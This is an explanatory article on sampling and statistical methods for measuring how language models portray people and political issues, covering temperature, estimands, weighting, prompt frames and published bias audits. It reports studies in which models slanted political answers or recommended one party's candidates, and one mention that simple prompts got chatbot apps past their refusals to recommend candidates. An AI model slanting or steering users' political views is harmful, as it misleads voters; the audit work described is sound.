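# Statistical Sampling Methods for Measuring How a Language Model Portrays a Subject

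## Why one answer does not show how a model portrays someone

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about politicians, companies, religious groups and public disputes. Every answer makes some claims about its subject and leaves out others, and repeating or rewording the question may produce a different selection. The model therefore has a range of possible accounts of the subject rather than a single one, and some are much more common than others. The *portrayal* of a subject is the distribution of claims, stances and emphases across the model's answers. A *claim* is one checkable or codable statement about the subject, and its *prevalence* is the share of answers that contain it. Statistical sampling can estimate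 prevalence from a manageable number of answers, much as a pollster estimates the views of a country from a thousand interviews.

People already use such measurements to make decisions. Developers test their models before release, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sets out the statistics for doing so. Academics audit models from outside. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for four months. Journalists run their own tests, and in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Companies track how often chatbots recommend their brands, and marketing budgets may depend on the results, though the lists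 change with nearly every query (Search Engine Journal, *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*). Before the US midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) raised the concern that chatbots' answers may also affect votes. European Union law calls for assessments of AI applications that influence elections, but *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) found no standard audit for the purpose. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, researchers who study voters' use of chatbots said it was too early for definitive conclusions about systemic bias, because they were still working out how to analyse their data rigorously.

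### How a model draws its words

A model does not compose a sentence whole. It works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The starting point is the text so far: the user's question, any instructions from the operator, whatever the system has looked up, and the part of the answer that already exists. From this the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

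p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*. A routine called the decoder draws one token, choosing token i with probability p(i). It adds the token to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next one.

Temperature controls how random each draw is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

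| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Every row uses the same scores. At a temperature of 0.5, the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, while at 2 it picks a different one more often than not. As the temperature falls towards zero, the chance of picking the top-scoring token approaches 100%, although the output of deployed systems can still vary somewhat at zero.

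One randomly drawn token can change much of an answer, because the rest of the text builds on it. Suppose a model is writing about a mayor and has reached the words "In her second term, she". If the next token is "opened", the sentence probably goes on to mention a library or a tram line. If it is "faced", a strike, a budget shortfall or an inquiry becomes much more likely, and later sentences will tend to stay on that subject. Two users who typed the same question can get different claims about the same person just because the model drew a different token.

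Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across the questions from one third to certainty, so its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was better than even and always gets it wrong otherwise, which raises the average to three quarters. This removes the noise but gives the wrong average for the original setting. The distortion could be worse when measuring a portrayal, because a claim that appears in a fifth of answers at the ordinary setting might disappear at zero, while users at the ordinary setting continue to read it.

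Besides word-by-word chance, answers differ because many chatbots search the web before they write, and the search can return different pages each time. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which summarizes Reddit posts. In the audit's set of small communities, repeated queries produced near-identical text 74.8% of the time when they retrieved identical material, and 0.01% of the time when the material differed. Search explains less of the variation elsewhere. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, repeating each prompt 50 times per engine and country. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time, and ChatGPT's lists still varied when both the search query and the cited sites were the same.

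Rewording a question adds to the variation between answers. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the small open model Qwen-3 8B answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two answers to equivalent wordings. Answers can also change with what users say about themselves. Every model that Cen and colleagues analysed changed its answers to election questions to some degree when the prompt included a line such as "I am a Democrat".

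The share of variation that comes from chance depends on what the auditor measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models propose uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats of each. Chance accounted for about 11% of the variation in how original the ideas were, but 34% of the variation in how many ideas the models gave. Creative tasks probably leave more room for chance than questions about a mayor do, so these percentages should not be applied to such questions. But if the share can differ this much between two features of the same answers, an auditor is unlikely to find a reliable estimate in someone else's study.

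### Portrayal and accuracy

An answer about a politician can consist entirely of true statements and still give a slanted picture, depending on which facts it includes, which it puts first and which it leaves out. Checking the facts is worthwhile, but it does not measure this slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) names several ways of slanting an answer, including cherry-picking (using only the facts that suit one narrative), leaving out the background a reader needs to understand an event, and "nut-picking" (presenting a group's most extreme members as typical).

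Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tested for this kind of selection. They assembled 1,907 questions about news events, each paired with one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from the centre and one from the right. They kept only questions that each article could answer alone, so missing information could not explain a lopsided answer. They then produced an answer from each article separately and broke these answers into about 71,400 small facts. About 5,200 of the facts came from one side only and seemed likely to sway a reader by their selection or emphasis. When models were given all three articles, their answers reproduced the slanted facts of some sides more than others, and newer or larger models did no better.

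This result depends on people's judgements about which true facts are slanted. The study's human annotators agreed only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an automated pipeline extended their judgements to the full set. Slant is harder to measure than factual errors such as a wrong date of birth, so an audit that reports slant should explain how its coders identified it.

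Fact-checking is still useful as a separate step. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The researchers compared the descriptions with Wikipedia summaries to check that each model had described the right person. They then had the same model rate, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. The first prompt did not ask for an opinion, so any approval or disapproval the rating picked up came from the description itself.

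Prevalence counts how often a claim appears in a model's answers, whether or not the claim is true. A model can repeat the same error in every answer, so consistency is not evidence of truth.

### An invented mayor and the vocabulary of sampling

Mara Ellison is a fictional mayor, and the claim of interest is that she faced an ethics inquiry. Users ask a chatbot three kinds of question about her.

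| Kind of question | Share of all questions | Answers that contain the claim | Contribution to overall prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 60% | 20% | 12 points |
| Policy record | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| Controversies | 10% | 70% | 7 points |
| All questions | 100% | | 22% |

The overall prevalence is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.22. More than half of the answers that mention the inquiry (12 in every 22) go to people who asked for a biography without mentioning scandal. In practice, an auditor would have to estimate all of the claim rates.

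The *population* is everything the auditor wants to describe, in this case all the answers users receive to their questions about Ellison. The *sample* is the part the auditor collects, say 100 of those answers picked at random. An *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample into a guess about the population. The simplest is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim, so if 22 of the 100 do, the estimate is 22%.

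An estimator can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. *Bias* is error in the same direction every time. An auditor who samples only questions about controversies will get an estimate near 70% every time, even with ten times the budget. (This is statistical bias, not political bias, and an unbiased estimator can measure a slanted portrayal.) *Variance* measures how much the estimates scatter when the auditor repeats the whole exercise, and is defined as their average squared distance from their own mean. One random sample of 100 might contain the Ellison claim 17 times and the next one 26 times, even though the model has not changed.

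Variation between rounds of sampling can reverse a finding. In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote stories about daughters and sons in five rounds. Language of agency, meaning assertiveness and achievement, leaned very slightly towards sons in some rounds and towards daughters in others, while language of warmth and connection leaned towards daughters in all five. A researcher who ran only one round could have reported either result about agency.

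The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the estimate. For a share p in a random sample of n answers it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so Ellison's 22% in 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 14% to 30%. If many auditors each drew such a sample and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

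All of this assumes that each answer adds new information, but often it does not. Ten answers to the same prompt form a *cluster*, a set of answers that resemble one another because they share a prompt, topic or user. An auditor learns less about the population from them than from ten answers to ten different prompts. On DROP, a reading test in which several questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, once the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

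A *stratum* is a part of the list of prompts that the auditor samples separately, such as the biography questions. A *weight* is the share of the population that a stratum or an answer represents. The biography stratum, for example, has a weight of 60%. If an auditor collected 100 answers from each of three strata and found the claim in 20, 10 and 70 of them, the raw share would be 100 out of 300, or 33%. Weighting the three results by 60%, 30% and 10% would give an estimate of 22%.

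### What one answer shows, and what ten show

A single answer either mentions the inquiry or does not, so an estimate based on it of how often the model mentions the inquiry can only be 0% or 100%. If 100 people each read one answer about Ellison, about 22 would see the inquiry mentioned and 78 would not, and people in either group could post a screenshot as proof of how the chatbot treats her.

Asking the same question ten times still gives only a rough estimate of how often the claim appears. Suppose, for simplicity, that every biography question has a claim rate of 20% and every policy question has a rate of 10%. If the auditor collects ten answers to a biography question, two will contain the claim on average, but there is an 11% chance that none will and a 12% chance that four or more will. The auditor also could not reliably tell the two kinds of question apart by the count, because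 exactly one answer in ten will contain the claim 27% of the time for a biography question and 39% of the time for a policy question.

Studies of real systems have found the same problem. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when two items were nearly tied for first place in an engine's answers, eight runs were enough to identify the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. Any two of the long reports shared only about one in eight of the people, organisations, products and other named things mentioned in either, and the tenth report still added new names. The study covered one system and one broad prompt, and short answers about a mayor would surely overlap more, but it shows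 that ten repeats can fall far short of covering what a model might write.

Asking the same question more times would not fix the Ellison audit. A thousand answers to a single controversies question would put the claim's prevalence at about 70%, with a standard error of only 1.4 points. That estimate is precise for that question but far above the 22% prevalence in what users in general read about her. Collecting one answer to each of ten questions, drawn at random from everything users ask, would give estimates that average 22% over repeated audits. However, each estimate would have a standard error of 13 points, and about 35% of such audits would include no question about controversies.

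## Deciding exactly what quantity to estimate

Both the 70% for a single controversies question about Ellison and the 22% for all questions about her can be correct, so the auditor has to decide which one to estimate before collecting data. The *estimand* is the exact quantity an audit aims to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, argue that many evaluations of AI never define one, because the evaluators only compute a score on a test set. They adapt a remedy from international guidelines for clinical trials. Under it, an evaluator states which population the result should cover, how to obtain the data and handle problems in it, what to measure in each case, and how to combine the measurements into one number.

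### The estimand as a weighted average

For a portrayal, the combined number is usually a weighted average:

θ = Σ w(q, u, s, t) × E[ m(Y) | q, u, s, t ]

Here q is a prompt, u a user, s a set of system settings and t a date, and Y is an answer the model gives under that combination. The measurement m(Y) might be 1 if the answer mentions the ethics inquiry and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the randomness in the model's word-by-word sampling. The weights w add up to one, and the sum runs over every combination the audit covers. If Ellison's auditor considers only one type of user, one set of system settings and one date, the sum runs over just the three kinds of prompt and equals the 22% calculated earlier.

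To choose the prompts, the auditor has to decide what counts as a question about Ellison. "Who is Mara Ellison?" obviously does. "Who should I vote for in the mayoral race?" doesn't name her but may well produce an answer about her, and an audit that leaves out such questions will miss what voters read about her in those answers.

The auditor has to decide which users' answers count. Tests from a fresh account show how the model portrays Ellison to new users, but its answers may differ when it has access to a user's history. The auditor also has to choose whether to average over answers or over people, since a campaign worker who asks fifty questions counts fifty times in the first average and only once in the second.

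System settings include the model version, any hidden instructions, web search, length limits, and whether the auditor uses the consumer app or the API, the interface through which developers build a model into their own products. In October 2026 the research group Convovo used the API to ask two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 US races, three times per race. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that among answers that chose a major-party candidate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat about 97% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 picked the Republican about 92% of the time. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, said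 that simple prompts later got the apps to make largely similar recommendations. OpenAI's objection is fair if the estimand is what ordinary ChatGPT users read, but it has less force if the estimand is what the model produces inside other companies' products.

The same study shows why the auditor must decide in advance how to treat refusals. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 1,437 answers, of which 1,111 chose a major-party candidate and 1,082 chose a Democrat. The 97% is the Democratic share of the 1,111 major-party answers. As a share of all 1,437 answers, it would be 75%, and Grok's would fall from 92% to 66%.

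Settings and prompts can change a result even more than this. The Washington Post tested six chatbots on political questions in 2026, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication, got similar results with the Post's instructions, which included a 30-word limit and a ninth-grade reading level. It then removed the restrictions step by step.

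| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own test | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. According to the replication, virtually no real users ask for 30-word answers, which is a good reason not to read the 80% as a description of everyday ChatGPT. The 16% would describe everyday ChatGPT only if people asked about these particular debates in these proportions, which neither test measured.

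The estimand should include dates because companies replace their models and chatbots find different web pages over time. An audit that runs for one week in October estimates the portrayal in that week. An auditor who wants to describe a whole election campaign has to spread data collection over the campaign.

### What to measure in the answers

Prevalence is the natural measure when the auditor cares whether readers come across a claim at all. An alternative is the claim's *share*, which is its mentions as a fraction of all the claims the model makes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) defines both measures for the websites that AI search engines cite, and they can also be applied to claims.

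Ranking claims by the number of statements about them can give a different order from ranking them by the number of answers that mention them. Suppose ten answers to biography questions about Ellison make 50 statements in total. Two answers make six statements each about the ethics inquiry, and six answers each say once that she opened a library. The inquiry accounts for more statements (12 versus 6), but the library appears in more answers (6 versus 2).

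| Claim | Answers containing it | Prevalence | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics inquiry | 2 of 10 | 20% | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Opened a library | 6 of 10 | 60% | 6 of 50 | 12% |

The library is three times as prevalent, but the inquiry takes up twice as much of the text. Both measures would rank the claims in the same order if coders counted each claim at most once per answer instead of counting repeated mentions. Share also depends on how much else the model writes. If the answers doubled in length by adding facts about the city budget, the inquiry's share would halve, although just as many readers would see it.

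Measuring stance takes more than a yes-or-no count. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers first classified each text as neutral, positive or negative towards the proposal in question. All three proportions are worth reporting because very different models can have the same average. A model that writes only neutral texts and a model that writes half its texts for a proposal and half against it both average zero, but every reader of the second model gets a one-sided text.

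Calling a distribution of stances slanted also requires a benchmark. One test in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used equal representation, with 20% for each of five categories of US political issues, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. ChatGPT's share for the moderately Democratic category was 14 percentage points above that benchmark. The test used only four or five queries per language model. Equal representation is also just one possible standard of fairness, and a different standard would give a different gap from the same answers.

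The estimate also depends on how strictly coders define slant. With fringe questions excluded, the replication of the Post's test found that 16% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. It also found that 73% showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side.

If the concern is unequal treatment, the estimand should be a gap between two subjects. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which studies models that simulate users, defines such a gap as the difference between two averages when the experimenter changes one named factor in the prompt and holds the rest at stated defaults. In an audit of mayors, the factor would be the mayor's name, and both mayors would get the same questions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a similar measure, in which a model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing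 one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. A gap does not measure how often a problem occurs overall, so a model that mentioned an invented scandal in 30% of its answers about each mayor would show no gap.

Sometimes an average is the wrong summary because a single bad answer could do serious harm, for instance by accusing someone of a crime. The auditor can then estimate the worst case, such as the highest claim rate for any prompt on a stated list. Among the three kinds of question about Ellison, the worst case is 70%, which doesn't depend on the weights. The highest observed rate tends to overstate the true worst case because of chance. If ten prompts all had a true rate of 20% and the auditor collected ten answers to each, the highest observed rate would be about 40% on average. It would rise further with more prompts, so a worst case is hard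 to interpret without the list of prompts and the number of answers collected.

### Weights for use and weights for coverage

The 22% for Ellison weights each kind of question by its share of real use. Giving each kind a weight of one third produces 33%, the same figure as pooling 100 answers of each kind. The model and its answers are the same in both calculations. The first estimates how often people who ask about Ellison read about the inquiry, and the second how often the claim appears across the kinds of question that the auditor chose to cover. (How weights enter the estimate once the data are in is a matter for stratified sampling.)

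Equal weights are useful to auditors outside the company, who seldom know what users ask. They also keep rare but important questions from having too little effect on the average, and the target stays the same when users' habits change. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight models on 200 stereotypes and gave equal weight to 18 conditions, which varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the perspective and the tone. They write that their weights "encode coverage, not deployment frequency", and they treat weighting by real use as a separate problem.

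The problem with an equal-weight figure is that it depends on how the auditor divides up the questions. If Ellison's auditor split controversies into two categories, the ethics inquiry and disputes with the council, and the claim rate were 70% in both, the equal-weight figure would rise from 33% to 42.5%. The use-weighted figure would stay at 22%, because the two new categories would share the original category's 10% weight.

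The question mix can change which model scores higher. In an example from Binette and Reiter, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, and Mistral 7b on 80% and 45%. If easy and hard questions are weighted equally, Mistral leads by half a point, 62.5% to 62%. Llama leads if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the mix.

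If an audit is meant to describe real use, a mismatch between its questions and those users ask biases the result. Garcia Bourrée et al. (2025), in *P2NIA*, show this for audits of classifiers (programs that sort people or items into categories), where an auditor who is mistaken about who uses a platform gets a biased estimate of its fairness. Their example is a model that predicts incomes, trained on data from California and evaluated in other states.

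### The questions on the list and the questions like them

An auditor who has settled the prompts and weights must still decide whether the result describes only those prompts or all similar ones. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The report defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed questions in a test and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to them, and compares the two using 22 models and three well-known tests.

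The same average score can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions from a larger population. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty for benchmark accuracy.

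Suppose an auditor writes 20 questions about Ellison and asks each one hundreds of times. The model always mentions the inquiry when answering four of them and never when answering the other 16. Prevalence on this list is 20%, with almost no uncertainty left. But for the wider universe of similar questions, the auditor has only 20 observations no matter how often each question is repeated, so the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 9 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 2% to 38%.

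A fixed list is enough for a developer who wants to know whether an update changed the answers to the same 20 questions. But readers will take a headline such as "Chatbot dwells on mayor's ethics inquiry" as a statement about questions in general, which a fixed list can't support. Even generalized accuracy may not support it, because NIST's wider universe consists of questions like those in the test. If the auditor wrote unusually hostile questions, the questions in that universe will be hostile too. A claim about real users needs prompts that represent what users ask.

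NIST's preferred statistical models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models scored about 83% on average on two sets of reasoning problems, but they were more consistent on individual questions in one set than in the other. Similarly, a prevalence of 20% could mean that one question in five always brings up the inquiry, or that every question brings it up a fifth of the time. In the first case a user can avoid the claim by asking something else, but in the second any question may produce it.

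Researchers also have to decide whether the models they test are a sample of possible models or the only models of interest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the appropriateness of language learners' replies, analysed ratings from three models. One measure of reliability, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 when the three were treated as a sample and 0.98 when they were treated as the only models of interest. According to the tutorial, the higher figure supports only a claim about those three models. Likewise, an audit of three chatbots can describe those three precisely but provide little evidence about chatbots in general.

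### OpenAI's two figures for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) reports two estimates that are easy to confuse. One came from a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and cultural issues. Each topic had five questions: emotionally charged liberal, calmer liberal, neutral, calmer conservative and emotionally charged conservative. A language model graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower was better.

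OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said its GPT-5 models reduced bias scores by about 30%. The models did well on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. About two fifths of the test prompts are charged, although OpenAI says the neutral or slightly slanted ones reflect typical usage. An average over the whole test therefore weights prompts for coverage, and the same models would probably average a lower bias score with weights that matched real use. The evaluation also left out answers that involve web search.

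For the other estimate, OpenAI applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and concluded that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This figure is the share of answers with a fault, whereas the test scores measure how serious the faults are. The post does not specify what score counts as a sign of bias, which matters because even OpenAI's own model answers did not score zero. The denominator also differs, because it includes every recipe, spreadsheet formula and homework answer in the sample, almost none of which could show political bias.

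OpenAI itself says that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If only political answers can be biased, then:

bias rate among political answers = bias rate among all answers / political share of all answers

A bound of 0.01% on all answers therefore allows very different rates among political ones.

| Political share of all answers | Highest bias rate among political answers |
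|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

If 1% of traffic were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased. If only a tenth of the political answers responded to charged prompts and all the bias occurred there, up to 10% of the answers to charged prompts could be biased. The true rates could be far lower.

OpenAI's post does not give the political share of ChatGPT's traffic, but figures for Claude suggest that the lower rows are realistic. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations in April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity below 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US election. People may use ChatGPT differently, and the political share of conversations is not quite the same as the political share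 of answers.

The text of OpenAI's post gives neither a sample size nor a confidence interval for the 0.01%, so readers cannot tell how reliable the bound is. Establishing a rate this low takes a very large sample, and even a few thousand answers with no biased ones would not be enough.

The traffic-wide rate is still useful because it measures exposure. Multiplying it by the total number of answers gives the number of biased answers a chatbot produces. Even a rate of 0.01% would amount to 100,000 biased answers in a billion. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* notes that Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, while many people felt that even a small share of such a large service could shape elections.

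A conditional rate, calculated only over answers on the subject, measures how the model behaves when the subject comes up. It is a better guide than a traffic-wide rate for a voter about to ask a political question, and for anyone comparing two models whose users ask about different things. It also doesn't change merely because users ask about the subject more often. In eight states that held primaries in May 2026, the political share of Claude conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May. If Claude had shown bias at the same rate in political answers throughout, its traffic-wide bias rate in those states would have risen by about a quarter, even though the model hadn't changed.

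Ellison's 22% is also a conditional rate, since it covers only questions about her. If one question in a million concerned her, the inquiry would appear in about 0.00002% of all the chatbot's answers, but a mayor would still have reason to worry if the people asking were her voters. If an auditor publishes the conditional rate and the subject's share of traffic, readers can multiply them to get the rate across all traffic. Readers who are given only the traffic-wide rate can't work out how often the model mentions the inquiry when asked about the subject.

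## Collecting prompts that represent what people ask

The 22% for Ellison assumes that the auditor knows which questions people ask about her and how often. In practice the auditor has to gather the questions from somewhere, and the list or procedure that supplies them is the *prompt frame*. A frame that leaves out some of the questions people ask causes *coverage error*. Its size depends on how many questions are missing and how much their answers differ from the rest:

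coverage error = missing share × (claim rate in the frame − claim rate among the missing questions)

Suppose the frame contains no questions about controversies. The biography and policy questions make up the other 90%, and their combined claim rate is 16.7%. The error is 0.1 × (16.7% − 70%), or about −5 points, so the audit would report 17% instead of 22%.

### Four sources of prompts

Logs of real conversations record what people typed when they wanted an answer. Companies keep the complete logs to themselves, so outside auditors rely on public collections, each of which drew an unusual group of users. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a public demonstration site, all from April to August 2023 and without user identifiers, according to *RAW* (2026). *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that people used the site mainly to evaluate models. WildChat's users got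 free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, in exchange for their conversations. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations that users had chosen to share by public link, so it probably omits much of what people prefer to keep private.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured how unusual WildChat is by comparing it with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Large differences appeared even among people who had used either service on ten days or fewer.

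| Topic of conversation | Bing Copilot, occasional users | WildChat, occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Simple factual look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations over six months of 2024, but they were always well under half of WildChat conversations. A sampling frame drawn from WildChat would therefore contain too many requests for essays and too few questions like "Who is Mara Ellison?". It would also contain prompts that no person typed by hand, because the later part of WildChat includes large batches of near-identical requests for tasks such as translation. Copilot's mix isn't a standard for every chatbot either, since it comes from only one product.

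Volunteers can supply questions that no public log contains, such as questions about the mayor of a small city. But people who join a study may ask different things from people who use a chatbot on their own. IssueBench, a test set described below, draws on five collections of prompts. In PRISM, which comes from a research project on what people want from models, 37.9% of the prompts were political, compared with 1.3% to 3.5% in the other four. A frame built from volunteers is also likely to miss people with little interest in the subject and questions that volunteers would be embarrassed to ask in front of a researcher. If the auditor tells volunteers that the study concerns Ellison's ethics, they will ask about her ethics.

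Researchers who write their own questions miss the topics they don't think of. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) warns that such prompts may not match the tasks or identities of real users. An auditor interested in the ethics inquiry will probably write too many questions about it. If half of the questions concerned controversies, 30% biography and 20% policy, the estimate for Ellison would be 43%.

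Models can easily generate thousands of questions, but these tend to be longer and more evenly spread across topics than real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found that real queries to a deployed search system averaged 7 words, while synthetic ones averaged 10 to 20. Having a language model expand each query before the search raised the share of queries with a relevant result by 33 percentage points on one synthetic set, but by only 14 on real queries. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions with ones that people wrote in a survey, for a system that handles matters such as exam deadlines. People wrote short questions about a few urgent needs, while the generated questions ranged across all the documents. Returning the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the people's questions and 0.233 on the generated ones.

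Telling a model to act as a user doesn't remove the gap. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real users in WildChat conversations, on a scale where zero means identical behaviour. On writing tasks, two groups of real users differed by 0.02, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.41, even though its developers trained it on WildChat. Most of the simulators behaved alike, so generating prompts with several models may add less variety than an auditor hopes.

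However, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found that synthetic text reliably reproduced the patterns of bias they saw in natural text. Their audit used 1.9 billion data points to compare how models treat different politicians, countries and companies. Artificial wording may distort such comparisons less than it distorts a prevalence estimate, because the same wording applies to every subject. Generated prompts are therefore safer for comparing Ellison with another mayor than for estimating how often users who ask about her read about the inquiry.

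### How IssueBench built prompts from logs

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined the realism of logs with the control of written questions in *IssueBench*. They began with the first message of every conversation in five collections (LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat, ShareGPT, PRISM and a set from Anthropic), 1.77 million prompts in total. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts, very short or long prompts, and prompts with coding terms such as "python", which left about 408,000. GPT-4 then classified 32,134 of these as related to politics.

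To find out which issues people raised, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers and groups prompts with similar numbers. The software sorted 19,661 prompts into 396 clusters of at least 15 prompts each. The researchers checked the clusters by hand and discarded spam, very toxic prompts and clusters whose prompts shared a format but no subject. They kept 212 issues, ranging from AI regulation to the Yugoslav Wars.

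In a separate step to collect phrasing, GPT-4 identified about 8,700 of the political prompts as requests for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each one with a blank and deleted any words that leaned for or against it, but kept the user's spelling and punctuation. A request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. This produced 3,916 different templates.

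Finally, the researchers gave each issue three framings, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", and put every framing into every template. This produced about 2.49 million prompts (212 × 3 × 3,916).

The result preserves how people phrase requests but not how often they make them. Every issue appears in every template equally often, including combinations that probably nobody has asked for, such as a chaotic rap about the Yugoslav Wars. Nearly two fifths of the political prompts fitted no cluster, so the issues they raised may be missing. PRISM supplied only 0.5% of the original prompts but more than 9% of the political ones, which gave its participants influence far out of proportion to their number. Prompts about a local politician like Ellison would form a cluster only if there were at least 15 similar ones.

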